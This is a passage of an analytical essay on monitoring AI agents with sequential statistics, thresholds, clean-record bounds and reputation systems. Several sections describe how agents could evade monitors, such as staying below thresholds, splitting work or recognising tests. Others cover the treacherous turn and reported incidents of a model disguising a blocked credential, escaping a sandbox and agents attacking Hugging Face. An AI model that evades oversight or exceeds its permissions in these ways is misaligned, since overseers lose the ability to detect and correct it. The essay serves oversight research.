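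Some failures can be detected without a baseline. Dubey also wrote a simple check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. On the same runs as the monitor, it caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. A company should use such checks wherever it can state a rule exactly, and keep statistical monitoring for conduct that no rule covers.

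### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that a standard statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. A reviewer who checks a dashboard every morning and stops when the result looks significant will raise false alarms more often than the test's stated error rate.

One solution treats evidence as winnings from a bet. The reviewer starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the agent is evading the approval limit, at odds that would be fair if it were well behaved. In the purchasing example, a split request doubles her money and a whole one leaves her with a third of it. A well-behaved agent splits 40% of requests, so the average result of betting €1 is

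0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = €1

The reviewer can't expect to profit from an innocent agent, no matter when she stops betting. Statisticians call a record of such winnings an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process as having an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the winnings will ever reach 1/α to α. If the agent is innocent, the reviewer's winnings have at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching €1,000, even if she checks after every request for ten years.

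The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. This is almost the same as Wald's upper boundary because the winnings here are the combined likelihood ratio. But the 0.1% now covers the agent's entire future record, whereas the simple rule allowed 0.1% for each action.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied the idea to AI agents. Their method starts with another program's scores for each step of a run. From past runs it learns how much more probable a series of scores is when the run will end in a wrong answer, and it raises an alarm when that ratio gets high enough. Because they estimate the ratios, Ville's guarantee no longer holds exactly. They therefore set the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. Here are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%:

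| Method | Wrong runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used as they are | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratios with a version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Scores with a threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught more wrong runs than the other method that kept within the limit. But a limit of 40% is tolerable only if a false alarm does little harm, such as when it means abandoning one attempt at a question and starting again. A company that suspends agents needs a much lower limit, which requires far more data. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take at least 10,200 runs that the company already knows to be good. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee also applies only while new runs resemble the old ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of an outdated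 baseline.

Betting, like Wald's sum, is slow to detect an agent that changes late. If the reviewer has lost nearly all her money during months of good conduct, she needs a long winning streak to recover it. *Learning to Detect Shifts* describes "e-detectors", which combine e-processes with Page's method so that old losses don't delay an alarm.

### What each mistake costs

None of these methods determines how low the error rates should be. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald left the investigator to decide what risks of a wrong decision to accept. One way to choose is to compare how much harm each of the two mistakes would do.

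Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, *M* the loss that a response would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of the same response if it is innocent. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that the odds of misbehaviour must exceed *F*/*M*. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the combined likelihood ratio *R*. With a base rate π, the company should act when

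*R* > (*F*/*M*) × (1 − π)/π

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the boundary for the running sum, with the sum starting at zero.

Since *F* and *M* differ between responses, each response needs its own boundary. Suppose a misbehaving purchasing agent would cost the company €20,000 if nobody intervened. Each row below compares a response with the next milder one by dividing its extra cost by the extra loss it prevents. The base rate is again one in 10,000.

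| Response | Cost if innocent | Loss prevented if misbehaving | Probability needed | Boundary | Signs of ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | €10 | €2,000 | 0.5% | 3.9 | 6 |
| Pause | €200 | €10,000 | 2.3% | 5.5 | 8 |
| Narrower permissions | €2,000 | €16,000 | 23% | 8.0 | 12 |
| Removal | €12,000 | €20,000 | 71% | 10.1 | 15 |

The amounts are invented, but a ten-minute review will nearly always need less evidence than removal. A company with only one boundary, at 6.8, would have to use it for everything. If it removed agents there, after ten signs, each agent would have about a 9% chance of being guilty. On average, a removal would waste about €10,900 on innocent agents and prevent a loss of about €1,900. If the company began reviews there instead, it would start them four signs after the evidence first justified ten minutes of someone's time.

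The milder responses also produce new evidence. A reviewer who finds a standing instruction to split orders can lower the sum, so most innocent agents need never reach the boundaries for harsher measures. The company can also reverse a pause.

The boundaries depend heavily on the base rate, which the company may know only roughly. If one agent in 100 misbehaves, every boundary in the table falls by 4.6. The boundary for closer review drops below zero, so reviewing every agent from its first day would be worthwhile.

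The table also leaves out the damage the agent may keep doing while the reviewer collects further signs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats when to act on an alarm as a separate decision and proposes policies for how long to wait.

Many companies can't estimate *M* because they have never caught an agent doing serious harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes how they can instead set a budget of false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within it. Its experiments use a budget because nobody had measured the costs. *Structural Baselines Matter* similarly recommends choosing a threshold by the number of alerts staff can handle.

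A budget keeps the queue short, but it can hide a shortage of staff. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring another reviewer, it has to raise the threshold to keep the number of alerts constant, and it will miss more misconduct even though its agents are no less dangerous. The company should at least calculate the ratio of costs its budget implies. If the threshold makes sense only when a missed fraud costs less than an hour of a reviewer's time, the budget is too small.

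### Who pays for false alarms

The company that sets a threshold usually bears much of the cost of missed misconduct, but other people bear part of the cost of false alarms. For example, a supplier may have to wait for payment when the company pauses the purchasing agent. If each mistaken pause costs suppliers €400, counting that cost raises the probability of misconduct needed to justify a pause from 2.3% to 6.9%. A company that ignores this cost will pause too many agents and won't be able to see the mistake in its own accounts.

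False alarms also affect some agents more than others. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of office agents and 10% of the agents that test computer security, whose legitimate work looks like an attack. If security agents make up 5% of the fleet, the overall rate is still just under 1%. The company will believe it has met a 1% target, but the people who depend on the security agents will be interrupted twenty times as often as everyone else.

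*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests requiring the limit to hold in every group or giving each group its own budget. Its experiments couldn't test this properly because some groups had too few examples. Small groups will often have this problem, and they are also the easiest to overlook in an average. Separate budgets also mean a higher threshold for security agents, which will miss more misconduct by the agents that could do the most damage. A better detector for their work would help more than moving the threshold.

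### When the agent knows the threshold

Publishing a threshold lets people who build and use agents see what leads to a suspension and challenge the ratios the company assigned. It can also deter misconduct if the agent or its operator cares about being caught.

Unfortunately, it also shows how much misconduct the company will tolerate. An agent that knows the boundary can stop just short of it, or mix in enough ordinary work to bring the sum back down. Evidence that was once informative may then lose its value, because the company estimated its likelihood ratio from agents that weren't trying to avoid detection. A cumulative sum still limits how fast such an agent can misbehave, which helps when each act does little harm but doesn't protect against a single grave act.

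Operators can also divide a job among several agents so that no single record reaches the boundary, or replace an agent whose sum is getting high. An operator or an attacker can also influence what counts as normal. Axelsson noted that someone might gradually train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, and a company that keeps updating its baseline from recent logs is vulnerable to this. He also recalled old advice that an intruder should try to get past a burglar alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

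There is little evidence on how well current detectors would handle attackers who adapt to them. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues checked, only one included such attackers. Their own experiments also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, so the ratio of 12 false alerts to each true one may be optimistic.

Keeping everything secret works poorly, because an agent can learn roughly where the boundary is by seeing which actions bring a response, and innocent people lose the chance to object. The company can publish the rules and the range of responses while keeping the exact ratios private. It can also review a random sample of agents regardless of their scores, so that an agent that stays below the boundary may still be reviewed.

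## What a clean record proves

An agent that never reaches any of these boundaries builds up a clean record, and eventually someone will want to trust it with more. Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 300 runs and nobody has found a problem with any of them. The manager wants to stop checking its payments, so he needs to know how often it is likely to fail. Dividing failures by runs gives an estimate of zero, which isn't credible.

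### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manager can ask how large *p* would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 runs. An agent that failed more often than that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Reading this as a 95% probability that the agent fails less than 1% of the time would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. If one of the 300 runs had failed, the bound would be about 1.6%.

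Some reputation systems, which score buyers and sellers by their past dealings, use the Beta estimate instead. After *s* good runs and *f* bad ones, the estimated chance that the next run will be good is

(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession treats all possible failure rates as equally likely at the start, then averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the record. After 300 clean runs, the estimated chance of failure on the next run is 1 in 302. The 95% upper bound is about three times higher because it is close to the highest failure rate that plausibly fits the record.

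| Clean runs | Time needed at ten runs a day | Upper bound on failure rate | Beta estimate of failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 days | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 |
| 300 | 1 month | 1 in 100 | 1 in 302 |
| 3,000 | 10 months | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| 3,000,000 | 820 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 million |

The estimate of 0.33% after 300 clean runs assumes that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand. Another common way to represent ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. If a wrong payment costs €5,000 and a check costs €12, the expected loss per payment is €17 under the first estimate, so the manager should keep checking, but €8 under the second, so he should stop. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicting advice, and also that the 95% bound can mislead when people use it as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Using that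 bound, which is 1% here, the manager would expect to lose €50 per payment and might spend far more on checks than they save. The paper recommends using whatever is already known, such as how often similar agents have failed. An assessor who doesn't want to rely on one starting assumption can take the worst result from a collection of such calculations, as Salako (2025) does in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

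### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that a program was that reliable. They described the observer's initial belief about the failure rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is

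((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

For an observer with no prior belief, this reduces to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. A year of perfect work therefore gives even odds of another perfect year. Even odds of a billion perfect hours would require a billion perfect hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Observers who need a million perfect hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe, before testing, that the agent can work perfectly for a million.

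Other kinds of evidence help only to a limited extent. If a company's last five agents all turned out well, the formula used for the Beta estimate gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of doing the same, assuming it resembles the others. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

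Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time had to increase almost twelvefold for the average time between failures to increase less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer who repairs the purchasing agent after run 300 can't simply keep counting from 300.

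Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They were replying to readers who thought the earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made doubts about the test set-up more important. A company might run three million simulated purchases with its agent without a failure, but the resulting bound of one failure in a million would apply only to simulated purchases.

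The 1993 paper's most useful suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants have separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Similarly, the purchasing company could have a person phone the supplier whenever its bank details change, no matter how clean the agent's record is.

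### Assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three requires independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because a program with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass extensive testing without failing. For example, 3,000 purchases might consist of 30 batches of 100 nearly identical orders. If an agent that handles one order in a batch correctly will handle them all correctly, the company has run only 30 independent tests. The bound is then about 10%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs.

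The runs must also come from the same kind of work and the same agent, and an update may make it a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If an agent has placed 10,000 furniture orders and negotiated 30 leases without trouble, the upper bound on its failure rate for leases is about 10%, and the furniture orders do little to lower it.

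High stakes require more evidence even if the work is the same. If an agent may spend €5,000 per order and its failure rate could be as high as 1%, it could waste up to €50 per order on average. To keep that figure at €50 after raising the limit to €50,000, the manager would need 3,000 clean runs instead of 300. Most of the record may also come from actions that could do little damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 clean actions would include about eight irreversible ones, and eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

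A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that found none. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*).

That share can be small. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If people noticed the purchasing agent's failures at that rate, 300 apparently clean runs would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 7% instead of 1%. Testers refused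 about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A long run of harmless requests may make people less likely to notice a harmful one, which would make the later part of a clean record weaker evidence than the earlier part.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

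### Good conduct while it pays

An agent that accidentally fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is good evidence against carelessness. But an agent with bad aims that is waiting for a better opportunity to act on them will complete all 300 runs as reliably as an honest one. A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two agents, however many runs it covers, as long as the first is still waiting.

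Two economics papers from 1982 explained why waiting can be rational. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson modelled a shop chain that faces one possible competitor after another. Fighting a newcomer with low prices costs the chain more than sharing the market. If every competitor knew this, the chain would have no reason to fight the last one, and therefore none to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. But if competitors see even a small chance that the chain likes to fight, a chain that doesn't will fight the early ones to maintain that belief. It gives in only near the end, when few competitors are left to deter. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*.

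The same reasoning applies to a dishonest contractor who runs an agent for the company. Suppose honest work earns him €100 a month and the contract has a 95% chance of continuing each month. His expected future income from it is

€100 × 0.95/0.05 = €1,900

Suppose a dishonest agent would lose his contract if he cheated, and the contract is worth more to him than €1,000 but less than €5,000. He will refuse to steal €1,000 but will steal €5,000. If his manager sees years of honest work and raises his limit from €1,000 to €5,000, he will have his first chance to steal more than the contract is worth to him.

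The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar argument to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system with aims its developers would reject has reason to cooperate while they can still switch it off, and to stop cooperating once they can't. He called this change a treacherous turn. Before it happens, one would expect both safe and dangerous systems to behave well.

The argument assumes that an agent has lasting aims and can tell when misconduct would advance them. There is some evidence for the second assumption. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and newer models may do better. This does not prove that models behave differently when they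 recognise a test, but it makes clean tests weaker evidence. If an agent recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves only when it believes the work is real, 300 clean tests include about 30 in which it might have misbehaved. The upper bound on its failure rate in real work is then about 10%. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper bound.

In the best-documented misconduct by OpenAI's long-horizon model, a scanner blocked the model's credential, and the model split the credential into two disguised pieces. According to OpenAI, it told the user why. An agent protecting its reputation would be unlikely to announce this. But investigators find open misconduct more easily than hidden misconduct, so the known cases can't show that agents never hide it.

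### A long record under changing conditions

Joudaki's essay *In Search of Lost Time* argues for long records despite these problems. It compares two people who both seem kind. A is kind, while B acts kindly only when there is something to gain. In a single conversation, a talented B may be impossible to tell from A, but over years both will experience success, boredom, envy, loss and chances to act anonymously. Keeping up the performance becomes harder for B, and a pattern begins to show.

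Joudaki therefore proposes a longitudinal test. Developers would keep a dated record of an AI system's tasks, tools, incentives and results. They would train the system on everything up to a certain date, look for deception and other misconduct in the following period, and repeat this for many dates. The December 2025 version of *In Search of Lost Time* looks for loyalty to the user, especially when the product earns more by keeping people hooked than by helping them.

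The essay supports the idea with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state has *d* dimensions, then under suitable conditions 2*d* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct that state. The comparison is suggestive at best because, as Joudaki admits, the theorem assumes a stable system and honest readings, whereas developers update AI models and a deceptive model would try to make its conduct uninformative.

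The claim about varied conditions is stronger. Suppose a strategic agent misjudges 5% of new kinds of situation and gives itself away each time. After 60 different kinds, its chance of having made no mistakes is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record would be good evidence of honesty. But once it has handled one kind correctly, another 10,000 examples of that kind may show nothing new. The purchasing manager would learn more from a month in which suppliers offer kickbacks, invoices go missing and a budget is about to expire than from another year of chair purchases.

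But the human comparison probably overstates how hard it is for an AI system to fake honesty. B gets tired and resentful, but a software agent may not. If it can work out what an honest agent would do, imitating one may take very little effort. The main thing it gives up is what it could gain by cheating, so the test needs opportunities to cheat that would be worth taking and that look unobserved. Developers can build these, but a model that is good at recognising tests may not be fooled.

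Joudaki concedes that "a perfect actor might keep acting", but argues that a motive which stays hidden forever is harmless in practice. That is true if the motive stays hidden in every situation the agent will ever face. But the argument offers little reassurance in Bostrom's case, where the agent keeps a clean record only until it no longer needs one.

### How people extend trust in practice

Users of Claude Code give it more freedom as they gain experience. The February study by Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching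 and stepping in rather than approving each action.

That may be partly right, but the figures don't show that a good record made people more trusting. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have needed time to discover the other setting. The figures on automatic approval covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day, and users that heavy may have wanted more automation from the start. The data also come overwhelmingly from software work, where running the code often shows whether it is correct.

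The kind of experience matters too. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Dealing with such problems every day teaches users a lot about whether the agent is useful, but very little about whether it will one day delete a database. Habit could also explain their trust. By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but the figures, together with the testers' poor results, suggest that many people had stopped reading the requests.

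### OpenAI from March to July 2026

A clean record can go out of date within months. By March, OpenAI's monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents, and no real conversation had set off a top-level alert. For ten million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. By July, OpenAI had suspended its long-horizon model for getting around restrictions, and some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

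The March record may have been accurate within its scope, because a model that openly explains its workaround might not count as scheming and so might not reach the top level.

The change of model explains much of the difference in behavior. In the contest where the long-horizon model spent an hour escaping its sandbox, earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. This is close to a controlled comparison, although it covers only one task. OpenAI adds that the earlier models were less persistent and "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". Some of their good conduct may therefore have come from a lack of ability rather than respect for the limits, in which case it would not carry over to a more capable model.

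The setting changed as well. The new model's runs were much longer, so each one gave it more opportunities to misbehave. If one long run had offered as many opportunities as 1,000 ordinary runs, the bound would have risen to 3 in 10,000 per run. Serious misconduct would still have been unlikely unless OpenAI made thousands of such runs, so length alone is probably not the explanation. A large group of agents under evaluation carried out the Hugging Face attack, and the record of coding agents doing everyday work was weak evidence of what such a group would do.

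But these differences only partly excuse relying on the March figure as a guide to trust. Every new model differs from the last, and companies build new models largely to do things the old ones couldn't. The March record also contained a warning below the top alert level. The monitor had already caught agents encoding commands to get past monitoring, and the long-horizon model later disguised a credential for much the same purpose. Someone who read only the count of top-level alerts would have missed the resemblance. The monitor may also have overlooked more serious cases.

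The same caution applies to the several weeks without serious circumvention that OpenAI reported after restoring access to the long-horizon model. An observer with no other information could infer about even odds of several more such weeks.

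## Whose record it is

Before restoring access to its long-horizon model, OpenAI trained it further and added a monitor. The weeks of good behavior that followed are therefore evidence about a slightly different system from the one that misbehaved. Whether both periods belong in one record depends on what the record is about.

### Six candidates

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate several things people mean by an agent's identity. The model is a set of trained weights, which stay the same until someone retrains them. The configured agent is that model with particular instructions and tools. A running copy is one process on one machine, and thousands of copies of the same agent may run at once. The operator is the person or company that has given the agent its authority. A record can also attach to an account, such as a login or payment address, or to the developer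 who made the model.

Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 300 clean runs, and then something changes. The table shows what happens to the record under each choice.

| The record belongs to | New model overnight | New instructions | A thousand copies | Account sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Starts again | Continues | One shared record | Continues |
| Configuration | Starts again | Starts again | Shared until their memories differ | Continues if the buyer changes nothing |
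| Running copy | Starts again | Continues | A thousand short records | Continues until the copy stops |
| Account | Continues | Continues | Shared if they use one account | Goes to the buyer |
| Operator | Continues | Continues | One shared record | Stays with the seller |
| Developer | Continues if the developer is the same | Continues | One shared record | Continues |

An account's record is the worst guide to an agent's conduct, because the same record continues after every change that could make the agent behave differently. It is also the record many companies have. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If three agents share a key, the log shows what was done with the key but not which agent did it.

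The configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory together) predicts conduct best, since it includes nearly everything that shapes what the agent does. But it changes constantly. For example, an agent that remembers its suppliers has a slightly different memory after every run, so strictly speaking, each run has a new configuration.

The other candidates suit narrower questions. If an attacker hijacked one copy, an investigator needs that copy's record. If a model tends to believe forged emails, the fault will probably appear wherever anyone uses the model, so it belongs in the model's record.

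One event can go into several records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists levels at which a database could file an incident, including the single instance, the user, one version of a system and all its versions. If the purchasing agent did pay €9,200 to a fraudster, the payment would count against both the model that acted on the email and the company that didn't require a telephone call. A reviewer who combines these records has to remember that they describe the same payment.

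### The case against reputations for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all. A reputation is a summary of past conduct that reaches people who did not observe it. Hu and colleagues describe it as a feedback loop, in which others observe the agent, rate it, and reward or punish it, and the agent adjusts. They give eight conditions for the loop to work:

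1. Persistent identity: the rated party lasts from one dealing to the next.
2. Continuity of conduct: its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. Repetition: the same parties deal with each other again.
4. Memory: both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
5. Observability: others can see its conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. Sensitivity to sanctions: a bad reputation hurts.
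7. Costly identity: a new name is expensive.
8. Social learning: others see what happens to offenders and behave better.

Humans roughly meet these conditions because they have bodies that persist, suffer and are hard to duplicate. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why agents do not. An agent has no fixed boundary, because an operator can replace its model, instructions, tools or memory while the name stays the same. It has no settled character, and they cite a study in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Punishment has no lasting effect on it, because its weights don't change during use and its operator can wipe or edit its stored memories. Finally, anyone who controls an agent can copy or discard it with almost no effort or expense.

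These weaknesses let a dishonest operator launder a reputation in three ways. The operator can put a worse model behind a trusted name, drop a name with a bad record and start a new one, or copy a trusted agent's abilities and sell an altered version that benefits from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues add that a reputation score can do harm even without fraud. People will delegate more to an agent with a high score and blame the score when things go wrong, although nobody is responsible for the score.

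They conclude that society should constrain agents in advance rather than keep trying to make them trustworthy through reputation. Under their proposal, cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, software would compare its actions with a declared specification as they happen, and the system would automatically restrict or stop an agent that departed from the specification.

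### How far the premises hold

Some of the eight conditions are needed for a record to inform, and the rest are needed only for it to deter. A record informs if others can observe the conduct, remember it and connect it to something that will behave similarly in future. It deters only if the rated party also expects further dealings, dislikes sanctions and can't easily escape them. A record can therefore be useful without deterring anything, as a boiler's maintenance record is to an engineer.

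Hu and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They say that reputation cannot be a basis for moral trust in agents, but that as a basis for statistical prediction it is only "degraded". However, they also call an agent's score systematically misleading, which is a much stronger claim. That claim is plausible for a public score that a dishonest operator can manipulate. It is less plausible for a company's private log of its own agent, because the company knows when it replaced the model and can start a new record.

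Records of individuals can influence other agents. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents divided points. When they could keep track of individuals, they favored a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, and when a member was involved in a scandal, only that member lost points. These results don't show that the agents judged well, or that anyone behaved better because they feared losing points.

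The missing boundary is the strongest of the four reasons, because it can break the link between past and future conduct without an outsider noticing. The changeable persona is weaker evidence against keeping records, because a failure rate already averages over good and bad days and remains useful as long as the mixture stays about the same. Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any behaviour a model has a nonzero chance of producing, some prompt can trigger it. The proof doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, which a record helps to estimate. The exception, again, is an agent that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching.

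They are probably right that a punished agent learns little. In their example, someone writes into an agent's context that it has been in jail. The agent may express remorse, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. This undermines deterrence, at least through the agent's own experience, but punishment can still protect against further harm. If the manager lowers the purchasing agent's limit to €500, an order for €4,600 will fail whether or not the agent regrets anything.

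Hu and colleagues reply that removing an agent is futile because an identical one can start in seconds. But the new copy can do damage only if somebody gives it the old agent's permissions. A company that withdraws a configuration's permissions stops every copy at once, which no employer can do with people.

Copying can make a record more informative. If a company runs a thousand identical copies of an agent and each completes three independent runs without a failure, the company has 3,000 clean runs of one configuration, enough for an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. Three good days from each of a thousand new employees would tell an employer much less about any one of them. But identical copies also share weaknesses, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the rest.

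### The objections they answer

One objection is that corporations have no bodies either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that people stand behind a corporation. Shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. That is true, but then something without a body can have a working reputation if the people behind it bear the consequences. An agent with a known operator is in much the same position. Those people need not be publicly identifiable. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that the wish for good standing still influences people who deal with one another under pseudonyms.

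Hu and colleagues have a stronger reply to the suggestion that agents will soon learn continually from experience. Such learning might make an agent sensitive to sanctions, but it would also keep changing how the agent behaves, so an agent that had learned from its punishment would no longer be the one its old record described.

They answer the objection that human identity is fluid too by saying that nobody can effortlessly copy a human or reset one to an earlier state. They answer the objection that models are becoming safer and more stable by saying that good training applies only to one configuration, which the operator can still replace. They say online marketplaces work because goods stay the same after they are reviewed and manufacturers are liable for defects. All three answers seem right, though the last suggests making agents more like goods, with stable versions and liable makers,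 rather than giving up on records.

Hu and colleagues also draw on court cases about dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has distinct personality states that may not share memories. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible, treat the states as symptoms, or hold the whole person responsible. The comparison helps with questions of blame, but it matters less to a manager who only wants to know whether next month's payments will go to the right account.

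### What free names cost

The condition that new identities be hard to obtain comes from economics. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) imagine many players who meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the history of every name, and after each round some players leave and others join.

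Cooperation is easy to sustain if nobody can change names. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This strategy fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer. The players could all agree to stop cooperating permanently after any cheating, but then one accidental cheat would end cooperation for the whole group.

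The solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway. This costs the newcomer 2 points, because she loses 1 instead of gaining 1. If players stay for a long time and established players cheat newcomers half the time, a new name costs an average of

½ × 2 = 1 point

That is exactly what a cheat gains by taking 2 points instead of 1, so cheating and starting again no longer pays.

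Honest newcomers take the same initial loss as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Established players recover only half of what newcomers lose, so the group loses about half a point for each person who joins. If players stay for ten rounds on average, that is about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that when new names are free, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

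If the dishonest contractor with the €1,900 contract can steal, rename his agent and get an equally good contract the same day, he loses nothing, and even €50 is worth stealing. But if every new agent has to accept terms that cost its operator €300 before customers treat it normally, he has reason to steal only when he can take more than €300.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat. A better and longer record attracts more business, so the agent handles more money that its operator could take. In their model, the operator weighs that gain against lost future income, the cost of recovering and any forfeited deposit. Cheating is therefore not always profitable even when a new name is free, since winning back customers can take a year. A deposit helps, but it also makes honest work more expensive and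 may lead the operator to put less effort into it.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to stop rich cheats will also keep out honest people who are poor. They prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each market. An intermediary checks who is asking and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Nobody learns who is behind the name, but a cheat can't get a second one. This works because the intermediary can tell people apart. It has no comparable way to tell copies of an agent apart, so it would have to issue the pseudonym to the operator.

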